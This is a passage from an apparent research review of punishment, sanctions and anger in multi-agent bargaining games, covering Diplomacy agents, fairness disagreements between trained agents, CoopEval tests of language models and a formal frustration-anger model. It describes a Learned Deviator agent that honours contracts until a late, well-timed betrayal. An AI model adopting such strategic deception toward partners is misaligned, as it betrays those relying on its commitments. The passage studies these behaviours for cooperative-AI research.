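At α = 1 the agent blocks the deviator, which lowers the agent's own chance of winning by 3 percentage points and the deviator's by 8. Attacking with everything would lower the deviator's chance by 5 more points but the agent's by another 7, so the agent does this only if α exceeds 1.4. In effect, α is the most points the agent will give up for each point it takes from the deviator.

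The same formula gives a severe rule in the ultimatum game, where a responder with α = 1 would reject every offer below half. If she is offered 2 units out of 10, she scores 2 − 8 = −6 by accepting and 0 by rejecting. The formula also makes the threat of punishment credible, because the agent no longer needs to expect any later benefit from carrying it out.

However, the punisher alone gives up some of its chance of winning to punish, while other players share the benefit. In the example, the other five players together have a 0.50 chance of winning if the agent advances elsewhere and 0.61 if it blocks the deviator. Their gain of 11 percentage points comes from the 8 that the deviator loses and the 3 that the punisher gives up.

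In the experiment, Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, though the deviators could still come out ahead when few of the seven players were Binary Negotiators. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Among honest players, both kinds of defensive agent behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators, so they keep all the benefits of making deals.

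### A deviator that waits

A Conditional Deviator is an easy opponent for agents with these defences because it breaks contracts for tiny gains and so makes enemies early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the danger of retaliation is below another. From then on, it acts as a Conditional Deviator.

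The measure of danger is low when even the strongest contract partner is too weak to do much damage. It is also low when that partner is so far ahead of the remaining players that it would already want to hold the deviator back, so provoking it changes little.

The researchers played more than 40,000 games with each pair of thresholds they tried, looking for the pair that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents. The best Learned Deviators hardly ever broke a contract.

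| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in win rate over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The remaining advantage of 1.7% is very small. If every game has one winner, the deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each opponent about 14.3%. The true advantage may be smaller, because sampling error over 40,000 games can shift the ratio by more than 1% in either direction, and choosing the best of many threshold pairs tends to favour lucky results. The deviator wins more than half of the games in which it breaks a contract, but it breaks contracts only when it is well placed and might have won many of those games anyway.

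A late breach makes sense because it leaves the victim few turns to retaliate before the game ends. Punishment becomes a weaker deterrent here for much the same reason as in a repeated ultimatum game with a known last round. Human Diplomacy players also sometimes keep their promises until a single decisive betrayal late in the game.

### Why the sanctioning population is only nearly stable

Kramár and colleagues describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near equilibrium, because the Learned Deviator does slightly better than the agents around it. A Sanctioning Agent that could learn might therefore start breaking contracts late in the game too. As more agents did so, punishing them all would hurt an agent's own results more, and it could gain by giving up punishment. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn in a separate summary, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, that these pressures can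 gradually erode cooperation. They suggest having agents meet over many games, or adding a system of trust and reputation.

This erosion could not happen in the main experiment, because the Sanctioning Agents did not learn. Their policy and value networks had been trained earlier, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning in a version of Diplomacy without communication. The researchers then froze the networks and added the contracts and the sanctioning formula. They chose α, and no agent could change it. In these contests, only the Learned Deviator's two thresholds were fitted to experience.

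The study is therefore good evidence that a fixed urge to retaliate deters an opponent that adapts to it, but it provides no evidence that agents would acquire the urge, or keep it once retaliating reduced their own payoffs. The consensus learners in the previous section started with a working punishment rule and abandoned it within 300 rounds, which gives some reason for doubt, although their game was very different.

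### When the parties disagree about what is fair

A breach in this version of Diplomacy was easy to recognise because the contract listed the permitted moves and every player could see what the others did. The agents also ranked contracts in the same way, so they had little to dispute about fairness. Companies that train negotiating agents separately cannot assume that any of these conditions will hold when the agents meet.

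Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues had examined this situation a year earlier in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In their terms, a bargaining problem has several efficient and stable outcomes, and the parties prefer different ones. A welfare function is a formula for choosing among them. For example, a utilitarian function picks the outcome with the largest total payoff, while an egalitarian one picks the outcome that is best for whoever gets less. Normative disagreement arises when developers train their agents on different but reasonable welfare functions.

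Their smallest example is an asymmetric version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players choose a concert without consulting each other. If both choose Bach, the first player earns 4 and the second earns 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each earns 2. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. The utilitarian choice is Bach, with a total of 5 against 4, and the egalitarian choice is Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. Tossing a shared coin gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product and so satisfy the Nash standard. In a symmetric version, with payoffs of 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial welfare function would accept the coin toss, an obvious compromise that the asymmetric version lacks.

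Punishment can make such a disagreement permanent. Stastny and colleagues prove that two agents can each have a strategy that works perfectly with a like-minded partner but fails completely when the two agents meet. Each strategy follows its own standard until the other player departs from it, then holds that player to the lowest payoff it can, forever. This threat supports cooperation between agents with the same standard. In the concert game, the first player punishes by choosing Bach, which limits the second to at most 1, and the second punishes by choosing Stravinsky, which limits the first to at most 2. If both punish at once, they attend different concerts in every round and earn nothing, which is the worst outcome.

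#### What the trained agents did

The experiments used a learning version of tit-for-tat. Each agent trains one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function with a partner and another that minimises the opponent's reward. During play, it compares what the opponent earned from its actual move with what the cooperative move would have earned. If the opponent has gained too much, the agent switches to the punishing policy for a time. Agents can make mistakes in this comparison even without normative disagreement. When Stastny and colleagues estimated the opponent's gain with long simulations, noise made agents detect defections that had not happened, so the researchers used a simpler comparison.

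In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a related coin-collecting game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated, since there was only one sensible way to do so. In the repeated concert game, agents with different welfare functions often failed to coordinate because they chose different concerts. They did not interpret this as defection, since an agent gains nothing by attending a different concert from the other, and they had no way to respond to it.

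A second learning method, whose agents account for how their behaviour affects what the opponent learns, produced similar failures in the concert game. These agents had no built-in welfare function. Some training runs settled on one concert and some on the other, so agents from different runs could clash over standards they had acquired by chance.

Mistaken punishment appeared in a bargaining version of the coin game. Two agents move around a grid containing a Cooperation coin, which they must collect together, and a Disagreement coin, which only the agent of the matching colour can take. Collecting every Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but one agent benefits more than the other. Under a standard that also values equality, the disadvantaged agent can occasionally take a Disagreement coin. A utilitarian agent interprets some of these moves as defection and punishes them by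 refusing to collect coins.

Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0 to 1, where 0 means cooperation fails completely and 1 is the best result under either of the two standards. The agents in the rows below play a different role in the game from those in the columns.

| | Utilitarian partner | Equality-minded partner | Partner open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian agent | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
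| Equality-minded agent | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agent open to both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score falls to 0.12 in only one of the two pairings with different standards of fairness, and is 0.92 in the other. This is probably because the misunderstanding depends on which agent holds which standard. If the advantaged agent is utilitarian, it punishes its partner for taking Disagreement coins. If the disadvantaged agent is utilitarian, it never asks for the extra coins that its partner would have let it take, so there is nothing to punish. Different standards therefore lead to conflict only when one party claims something that the other's standard forbids.

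### Adapting to the other party's standard

Stastny and colleagues propose that agents check for a difference in standards before punishing. Each agent receives a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the opponent's behaviour fits a different function in the set, the agent draws again from the set and may switch. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the failed pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the equality-minded agent accepted both standards, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian agent did. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no standard.

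An agent that adapts can also be exploited. In the concert game, the first player prefers that both attend Bach, which earns it 4. If it accepts either concert and its partner insists on Stravinsky, it earns 2. That is better than the 0 it would earn by refusing to adapt, but the partner gains by insisting. A designer who expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to build an inflexible one, and two inflexible agents that insist on different concerts both earn 0.

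Stastny and colleagues show that better engineering cannot remove the trade-off between being safe from exploitation and cooperating fully with partners that hold other standards. Suppose the first player's strategy supports Bach as an equilibrium, so a partner cannot gain by refusing to go along with it. A partner that insists on Stravinsky must then earn no more than 1 against this strategy, its payoff at Bach. But if the first player gives way and joins it at Stravinsky, the partner earns 2. A strategy that always gives way to avoid conflict therefore makes stubbornness profitable.

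The remedy also makes recognising standards easier than it would be in practice. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly and had only two welfare functions to consider, both written by the researchers. An agent that has to infer what its opponent values could mistake an unfamiliar idea of fairness for greed, and a greedy agent could benefit from this confusion. Some agents punish on even weaker grounds, such as a suspicion that the other party is manipulating them.

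### Punishment that fades when it fails

In both of these older studies, the agents' punishment rules did not adjust the strength of punishment based on results. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that does. They tested it in a public-goods game and several grid games about cooperation, none of which involves bargaining over offers.

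Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most. If the other agent takes one of the more harmful actions, the first agent counts this as a defection and punishes it. The punishment lowers both agents' payoffs, and more harmful actions lead to larger losses for both. In one test, a player that contributed nothing received the full punishment, players at two levels of partial contribution received 79% and 70% of it, and full contributors received none.

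The agent's probability of punishing a defection starts at 1 and falls with each period in which punishment has failed to reduce defections. If it has failed in three of four past periods, for example, the agent punishes the next defection with probability one quarter. This saves money against an opponent that will never change.

In the public-goods game, five players each hold 1 unit and may put it into a common pot, which triples and is then divided equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its unit and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a defector δ, the total fine of 4δ exceeds the 0.4 saved by defecting when δ is above 0.1. In the experiments, groups cooperated fully with fines of 0.3 or more, even when punishing cost the punisher as much as 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if that cost was 0.4 or less.

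Unlike the Diplomacy agents, these agents kept learning how to play while the punishment rule was in force, and they learned to avoid the fines. This supports the idea that a built-in rule can shape how learning agents behave. The designers wrote the rule, however. When Tang and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learners the option to punish, most did not learn to use it effectively. Another method gave agents an artificial reward for punishing, and in the coin game its agents punished every action and collected nothing.

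Most of the improvement came from identifying harmful actions correctly. In the coin game, replacing the trained network with a random one cut the agents' combined reward from 24.6 to 0.01. Fixing the probability of punishment at 1 made almost no difference when all the agents used the same method, because they soon stopped defecting. The adaptive probability did reduce wasted punishment against opponents that kept defecting even when punished.

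That feature could also be a weakness, because an opponent that understood the rule could keep defecting until the punishment faded. None of the opponents in the tests was designed to do this. The definition of defection also leaves the problem of normative disagreement unsolved. An agent that counts whatever hurts it as a defection would probably punish a disadvantaged partner for taking a fair share, just as the utilitarian agents did.

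### Punishing a partner or changing the rules

Punishment by the players is one way to keep agents to an agreement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with several alternatives, using six language models in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players do best together by naming a high price, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points.

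Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners and saw how each new partner had behaved before. Both systems relied on players to treat defectors worse. Mediation and contracting instead built the consequences of defecting into the rules of the game. In mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator that followed a published plan, such as cooperating if everyone had delegated and defecting otherwise. In contracting, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did, which the game then enforced.

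An enforced payment can punish a defector without reducing the victim's own payoff. In this study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its victim 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

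Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's past partners shown | 0.23 | not calculated |
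| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracting | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation with credible threats, so most of the differences come from how the models played. The ranking is not precise, since the margins for repetition and mediation overlap, but reputation was clearly weak. Under reputation, the models defected against most partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers with no record, which gave players little reason to build a good reputation.

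Agents could break the Diplomacy contracts, so the contracts' value depended on the threat of retaliation. Contracts in *CoopEval* bind the players, so their high score is evidence for outside enforcement, which real negotiating agents may not have. The results after selection also don't contradict the worry that sanctioning erodes, because selection could only change the proportions of six existing models. It could not produce a new strategy that waited for a good moment to defect, as the Learned Deviator did.

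Contracts also left open how the players would share the gain. One version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts. At least one proposed contract usually had every player's approval. The exception was the trust game, the only one of the four games in which players have different roles. The models also had more trouble writing workable contracts for that game, so the disagreement may have come from poor proposals as much as from conflicting ideas of a fair deal.

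## How frustration and blame lead to punishment: a formal model

The Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy put a fixed weight on harming an agent that had broken a contract, however small or predictable the breach. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, let this weight depend on how disappointed the punisher is and whom she blames. They designed the model for people. Its main idea, that people often get angry when they unexpectedly fail to get something they wanted, comes from psychology. The model covers two-stage games, so it describes anger at a single offer, and modeling anger that builds up over many rounds requires further assumptions.

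### From a missed expectation to a rejection

Frustration is the amount by which the best payoff still available falls short of what the player expected at the start. For player i it is

F<sub>i</sub> = max{0, E[π<sub>i</sub>] − max<sub>a</sub> E[π<sub>i</sub> | a]}

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the player's material payoff, E[π<sub>i</sub>] is the payoff she expected before anyone moved, and the last term is the highest payoff she can now expect from any available action a. A player who expected 1 and can now get 2 is not frustrated, even if she had planned an action that would earn her nothing. A player who moves first cannot be frustrated, because nothing has happened yet.

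She then chooses the action with the highest value of

E[π<sub>i</sub> | a] − θ<sub>i</sub>B<sub>ij</sub>E[π<sub>j</sub> | a]

Player i's utility is her own expected payoff minus a term for each other player j. This term is j's expected payoff multiplied by i's sensitivity to anger, θ<sub>i</sub>, and by the frustration she blames on j, B<sub>ij</sub>. Blame can never exceed frustration.

The product of sensitivity and blame has the same role as α in the Diplomacy formula, but it is zero until something disappoints the player and then grows with the disappointment.

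Suppose a proposer can offer a split of 5:5 or 9:1, with his own share first, and the responder can reject only the 9:1 split. She expects the 5:5 offer with probability 0.8 and plans to accept either offer, so her expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. After a 9:1 offer, the most she can get is 1, so her frustration is 4.2 − 1 = 3.2. Under simple anger, the most basic version of the model, she blames the proposer for all of it. Accepting is worth 1 − θ × 3.2 × 9 = 1 − 28.8θ to her, and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects if θ exceeds 1/28.8, or about 0.035.

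If she had expected the fair offer with only 0.2 probability, her expected payoff would have been 1.8 and her frustration 0.8. Accepting the greedy offer would be worth 1 − 7.2θ, so she would reject it only if θ exceeded 1/7.2, or about 0.139. A responder with a θ of 0.1 therefore rejects the greedy offer if she was optimistic but accepts it if she was pessimistic.

The responder's own plan also affects her frustration. If she plans to reject a greedy offer, she expects to earn nothing from it, which lowers her expected payoff and leaves her less disappointed when the offer arrives.

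| Expected chance of the fair offer | Plan for the greedy offer | Expected payoff | Frustration | Rejects if θ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Accept | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | Reject | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 | Accept | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | Reject | 1.0 | 0 | Never rejects |

The pessimistic responder may have no firm plan that she would carry out. With a θ of 0.25, she would be angry enough to reject if she had planned to accept, but would accept calmly if she had planned to reject. She would stick only to a random plan. If she plans to accept with probability γ, her frustration is 0.8γ, and she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting when 7.2θγ = 1, which gives a γ of about 0.56. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, prove that in consistent plans of this kind, responders become less likely to accept a greedy offer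 as they become more confident of a fair one.

With a constant θ, the model predicts more rejections of the same percentage offer as the sum grows, but Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer. If all the amounts in the example are ten times as large, the optimistic responder gives up 10 by rejecting, but her frustration rises to 32 and the proposer's share to 90. Accepting is worth 10 − 2,880θ, so she now rejects if θ exceeds 1/288. Sensitivity to anger would have to fall as the stakes rise, or frustration would have to depend on the share of the sum and not the amount. Battigalli and colleagues take no position on whether their measure can be used to compare frustration correctly across different situations.

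### Three ways to assign blame

Under simple anger, a player blames every other player in the game for the whole of her frustration:

B<sub>ij</sub> = F<sub>i</sub>

Under anger from blaming behaviour, she asks how much better she could have done if j had acted differently:

B<sub>ij</sub> = min{F<sub>i</sub>, max(0, C<sub>ij</sub> − E[π<sub>i</sub> | now])}

C<sub>ij</sub> is the highest payoff player i could have expected if j had chosen another action and all other moves, including those of chance, had stayed the same. She subtracts the payoff she expects now from C<sub>ij</sub>. A player who had no move cannot be blameworthy under this rule.

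Under anger from blaming intentions, she asks whether j meant her to get less:

B<sub>ij</sub> = min{F<sub>i</sub>, i's estimate of (M<sub>ij</sub> − P<sub>ij</sub>)}

M<sub>ij</sub> is the most that j thought he could give her, and P<sub>ij</sub> is what he expected to give her under his actual plan. She cannot observe either, so this version depends on what she believes about his beliefs.

Simple anger and blame for behaviour always coincide in a two-player ultimatum game, because the proposer alone could have prevented the loss. Blame for intentions can be smaller. Suppose the optimistic responder receives the greedy offer but thinks the proposer had planned to make it with probability 0.25 and had expected her to accept. The most he could have given her was 5, and on average he planned to give her 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. She blames him for this shortfall of 1, out of her 3.2 units of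 frustration, so she rejects only if θ exceeds 1/9. If she thinks he had always meant to be greedy, the shortfall is 4, which is more than her frustration, so she blames him for all of it.

#### When chance causes the loss

Battigalli and colleagues use the example of a handyman and his apprentice to show how simple anger differs from the other versions. On a good day both earn 2. On a bad day, the handyman hits his thumb with a hammer by chance. If he then carries on, he gets 1 and the apprentice gets 2. If he attacks the apprentice, both get nothing. Suppose bad days have a probability of 0.1 and he plans to carry on. He then expects 1.9, so his frustration after the accident is 0.9. Under simple anger, carrying on is worth 1 − 1.8θ to him, so he attacks if θ exceeds about 0.56. Under the other two versions he never attacks, because the apprentice neither caused the accident nor intended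 it.

Blame for behaviour and blame for intentions lead to different predictions when a reasonable choice turns out badly. Suppose an adviser invests for a client and can choose a safe option that pays her 4, or a risky one that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. The client expects him to choose the risky option, so she expects 5. He does, but it pays 0, so her frustration is 5. The safe option would have given her 4, so she blames his behaviour for 4 units. But the risky option had the higher average payoff, and if she believes he chose it for that reason, she does not blame his intentions.

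#### When there is a bystander

In another example from Battigalli and colleagues, the proposer chooses between splits of 2:2 and 3:1, and a bystander takes no part in the bargaining. The responder can reject the greedy 3:1 offer, accept it normally, or accept it in a way that takes x units from the bystander at no cost to herself. Under simple anger, a frustrated responder prefers hurting the bystander to accepting normally. If x is greater than 3, she also prefers it to rejecting the offer, because she keeps her 1 unit and destroys more than the 3 units that rejection would take from the proposer.

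The proposer can then make the greedy offer without risking rejection, because the angry responder hurts the bystander instead. Under anger from blaming behaviour, the responder has no reason to hurt the bystander. A responder who expected a fair offer may still reject the greedy one, and that risk can deter the proposer from making it.

An unharmed observer has no motive to punish in this model, because frustration depends only on a player's own payoff. *Frustration and Anger in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, includes a player who can punish after two others have chosen, but their choices may reduce her own payoff from 2 to 1. The later version acknowledges that people may also be angry about unfairness that does not reduce their own payoff, and leaves this to future work.

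### When anger makes a threat credible

Anger can make a threat of rejection credible even in a single round, because an angry responder prefers to reject a greedy offer once it is made. Suppose she is certain that she will be offered a 5:5 split. A 9:1 offer would then give her a frustration of 4, and under simple anger or blame for behaviour she would reject it if θ exceeded 1/36. A proposer who knows this offers 5:5, as she expected.

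The same responder can also end up with the worst outcome, because a 9:1 offer does not frustrate her if she is certain it is coming. She accepts it, so a proposer who knows this has an incentive to make it. Being quick to anger protects her only if she also expects to be treated well and the proposer knows this.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that in games with one leader and one follower, an anger-prone follower never earns less in equilibrium than one who cares only about money. The proof assumes that neither player ever chooses between outcomes that give them the same payoff. The follower can benefit because the threat of anger deters the leader from greedy choices. In equilibria without random choices, nobody is frustrated in actual play, so nobody punishes. The result does not extend to games with a second follower. In one example, the threat of one follower's anger leads the leader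 to choose an option that gives the other follower 2 instead of 3.

When the responder blames the proposer for his intentions, the threat of rejection can disappear. Battigalli and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, in which players remain certain of each other's plans even after a surprising move. A responder who was sure that the proposer planned a fair offer therefore treats a greedy one as a mistake, does not blame him for it, and accepts. This result depends largely on the assumption that she learns nothing about the proposer from a surprising offer. The 2016 version also considers an equilibrium in which different people in the same role may have different plans, so an offer can reveal what the proposer intended.

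If players may choose at random, the effect of the responder's irritability, θ, on offers also depends on the kind of blame. With splits of 2:2 and 3:1, simple anger allows an equilibrium in which the proposer is greedy with probability 3/4 − 1/(4θ), which rises from 50% when θ is 1 to 62.5% when θ is 2. Greedy offers become more common because a more irritable responder must have lower expectations to be willing to accept any of them. Blame for intentions allows a further equilibrium in which the probability is 1/(4θ), which falls from 25% to 12.5% over the same range. Here the responder excuses some greedy offers because the proposer usually means to be fair, and a more irritable responder requires better intentions.

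### How the model differs from inequity aversion

An inequity-averse responder rejects a 9:1 offer, which leaves her 8 units behind, if each unit she is behind reduces her satisfaction by more than an eighth of a unit. This threshold is the same whether she expected the fair offer with probability 0.8 or 0.2, whether the proposer or a coin toss decided the split, and whatever alternative the proposer passed up. In the anger model, her decision depends on her expectations and the forgone alternatives, and in the two versions with blame it also depends on what caused the offer.

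One way to test inequity aversion is to keep an offer constant and change the proposer's alternative to it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher did this in an experiment that Aina and colleagues describe. Responders rejected 44% of 8:2 offers when the alternative was 5:5, and 27% when it was 2:8. Inequity aversion predicts no difference, because accepting or rejecting 8:2 had the same consequences in both cases.

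The anger model can explain why responders rejected 8:2 more often in the first game, if they foresaw how often proposers would choose it and planned to accept. Proposers chose 8:2 in 31% of the first games and 73% of the second. The alternative gave responders 5 in the first game and 8 in the second, so they expected 4.07 and 3.62 respectively. Their frustration after an 8:2 offer was then 2.07 in the first game and 1.62 in the second. It was lower in the second, even though they missed out on more, because they expected 8:2 more often. However, responders may simply have excused proposers whose only alternative was to keep 2 for themselves.

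Models of reciprocity, in which people respond to unkindness with unkindness, can account for that excuse. Unlike in the anger model, the responder reacts to how kind she thinks the proposer meant to be, and her own forecast of the offer has no direct effect. In the thumb example, a handyman motivated by reciprocity would also have no reason to attack the apprentice.

Anger and inequity aversion may well occur together, and Aina and colleagues combine them by subtracting a term for each from the responder's utility. Suppose each unit by which the optimistic responder is behind lowers her utility by 0.05. A 9:1 offer leaves her 8 units behind, which removes 0.4 of the 1 unit she would gain by accepting. She then needs a θ of only 0.021 to reject the offer, compared with 0.035 for anger alone.

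### How the model fares with people

Aina and colleagues tested the model on 352 students at Bocconi University, who played one anonymous round in pairs. The proposer could choose a greedy offer, which the responder could reject, or a default split, which took effect automatically. The default gave the proposer €8 and the responder either €8 or €11, depending on the version of the game. The greedy offer was the same in both versions.

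The researchers also varied when the responder decided. Some responders saw the proposer's choice first, while others decided whether to accept a greedy offer before knowing whether they would receive one. In the model, the second group cannot be frustrated when they decide, because nothing has disappointed them yet. Before the game, all responders guessed how many of the other proposers in their session would choose the default. If this task counted towards their earnings, they received €10 for a correct guess and €2 for a wrong one.

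The responders accepted greedy offers at the following rates.

| | Default gives responder €8 | Default gives responder €11 |
|---|---|---|
| Responder sees the offer first | 51% | 57% |
| Responder decides in advance | 73% | 79% |

Responders who had seen the greedy offer were 22 percentage points less likely to accept it, as the model predicts. Inequity aversion alone does not explain this gap, because the choice has the same consequences either way. However, Aina and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found more rejections when responders decided in advance. They suggest, plausibly but after the fact, that those responders had to state the lowest offer they would accept and may have treated the question as a chance to make a demand.

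Expectations were also related to rejection in the predicted direction. Among responders who saw a greedy offer, those who rejected it had put the chance of the default at 62% on average, compared with 42% among those who accepted. This evidence is limited because the researchers measured expectations rather than assigning them. Someone with strong views about fairness might both expect fair offers and reject greedy ones. Consistent with this, the same pattern appeared among responders who decided in advance (67% and 51%), where the model predicts no effect. The link between expectations and rejection was somewhat stronger among those who saw the offer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aina and colleagues suggest that people may feel some frustration just from imagining a greedy offer.

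The main prediction about payoffs failed. Responders who saw the offer put the chance of the default at 54% in both versions, so those who could have received €11 had a higher expected payoff and should have rejected more often. Instead, they accepted more often, by about 5 percentage points. The standard error is about 12 points, and only 72 responders in this part of the experiment received a greedy offer, so a moderate effect in the predicted direction remains possible. Aina and colleagues suggest that responders may have felt more moral outrage in the €8 version, where the proposer had turned down an equal split. If so, the model omits a source of anger that matters in bargaining.

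Anger also did little to deter proposers. They chose the default in about 36% of games, and did so about as often whether responders decided before or after seeing the offer. When responders saw the offer before deciding, proposers expected them to accept 70% to 73% of greedy offers, far more than responders actually accepted.

Experiments that manipulate expectations provide better evidence of their effect. Battigalli and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Sanfey in which students rejected low offers more often if they had heard that a typical offer was $4 to $5 than if they had heard $1 to $2. Xiang and colleagues changed the distribution of offers without telling the participants, who also rejected more often when they had come to expect higher offers. Both changes may have altered what people considered fair as well as what they expected. Experiments with the power-to-take game, in which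 one player claims part of another's income and the other can destroy some or all of that income before the transfer, help separate the two. The victim's anger depended on how far the claim exceeded what they had expected, while its distance from what they considered fair had no significant effect.

#### Evidence on who gets the blame

The three versions of blame have had less testing. *Testing the impact of frustration and anger when responsibility is low* (Persson, 2018) examined cases where the person who could be punished had little or no responsibility for the loss, and found only limited support for the model. Unmet expectations seemed to produce negative emotions, but an earlier version of the study, *Frustration and Anger in Games* (Persson, 2016), concluded that these emotions generally did not affect behaviour as much as the model predicted.

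Battigalli and colleagues note that participants in a version of the thumb game did not punish, and they take this as evidence for blame over simple anger. Aina and colleagues conclude from the same research that the lack of punishment also counts against the rule that blames people for what could have been, because in the game they describe, chance and another player's choice together caused the low payoff.

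By contrast, an experiment by Gurdal and colleagues fits blame for behaviour better than blame for intentions. One person chose between a safe and a risky investment on behalf of another, much like the adviser in the earlier example. Many of the people affected punished the investor for a risky choice only when it turned out badly, even though the investor's intention was the same whatever the result. The experiment did not measure expectations or frustration, so it does not show that frustration caused the punishment. Overall, the evidence counts most clearly against simple anger, but it does not settle the choice between the other two versions.

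### What the model would require of a learning agent

All these experiments tested the model on people, so they don't test its predictions for learning agents. Some of the model's ingredients have counterparts in those agents. Xiang and colleagues connect disappointing offers with reward prediction errors, the gaps between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected. A value learner uses the same kind of gap to update its table. When the gap is negative, however, the learner only lowers its estimate for the action it took, which gives it no reason to reduce its partner's payoff.

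A designer could supply that reason by adding the blame term to the agent's decision rule but, as with the Diplomacy agents, this would not show whether an agent can learn it. A more informative test would use agents trained only on their own payoff. A researcher could give such an agent the same low offer after a series of generous offers and after a series of poor ones, both times in a round it has learned to recognise as the last. If it rejected the low offer more often after the generous offers, its behaviour would match the model's central prediction, and hope of better offers later could not explain the difference. An agent whose table lists only the current offer and whether the round is the last would respond the same way in both cases, unless its stored values had changed in the meantime.

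## Anger and suspicion that build up over repeated rounds

The frustration model covers a single exchange, but in two models of repeated play, agents remember bad treatment. In the irritation model, disappointing moves push an agent towards selfish, short-sighted play, and better moves calm it down. In the ℵ-IPOMDP, an agent permanently stops cooperating when its partner's behaviour no longer fits any kind of partner it knows. Both models use Bayesian planners. As in the Diplomacy experiments, designers wrote the punishing behaviour, so neither model shows that agents would learn it.

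### Irritation in a trust game

In *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) studied a ten-round trust game, in which players exchange money but do not bargain over a split. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and chooses how many to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends a and the trustee returns b, the investor earns 20 − a + b and the trustee earns 3a − b.

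Suppose an investor with 20 sends 10, which is tripled to 30, and the trustee returns half. The investor ends the round with 25 and the trustee with 15. If the investor had sent nothing, it would have kept 20 and the trustee would have earned nothing, so refusing to invest costs the investor 5 and the trustee 15. Refusing is costly punishment only if the investor could have expected more than a third of the tripled sum back, because a third only repays the investment. An investor that expects a third or less loses nothing by refusing, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma loses nothing by ceasing to cooperate with a defector.

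Each player has an irritation weight v, which starts at 0. If the partner's move is worse than the player expected, v rises by ζ, up to a maximum of 1. If the move is better than expected, v falls by ζ, down to a minimum of 0. The number ζ is the player's irritability, and it can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The weight then determines how the player mixes two ways of choosing a move a:

π(a) = (1 − v) π<sub>calm</sub>(a) + v π<sub>irritated</sub>(a)

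Here π(a) is the probability of choosing a. A calm player plans up to four rounds ahead, uses what it has learned about its partner, and may feel guilty about earning more than the partner does. An irritated player considers only its own payoff in the current round. Its choices are still partly random, but an irritated trustee that has received 30 units keeps all of them about 92% of the time. A trustee with a weight of 0.5 that would always return half when calm keeps everything about 46% of the time.

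An irritated player harms its partner because it has stopped thinking about the future, not because it values the partner's losses, as the angry responder in the frustration model does. A slightly poor return raises v by the same ζ as a return of nothing, so the size of a disappointment makes no difference. But a player that has learned to expect poor returns is no longer irritated by them.

Players also estimate how irritable their partner is, and update this estimate after every move. Their starting beliefs range from near certainty that the partner cannot become irritated to near certainty that the partner is as irritable as possible. No player takes its own future irritation into account. Hula and colleagues based this assumption on research showing that calm people are bad at predicting what they will do when they are emotional.

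#### One poor return, with and without repair

Hula and colleagues simulated an investor with an irritability of 0.5 and a trustee that never becomes irritated. The trustee initially puts the chance that the investor is irritable at 50%.

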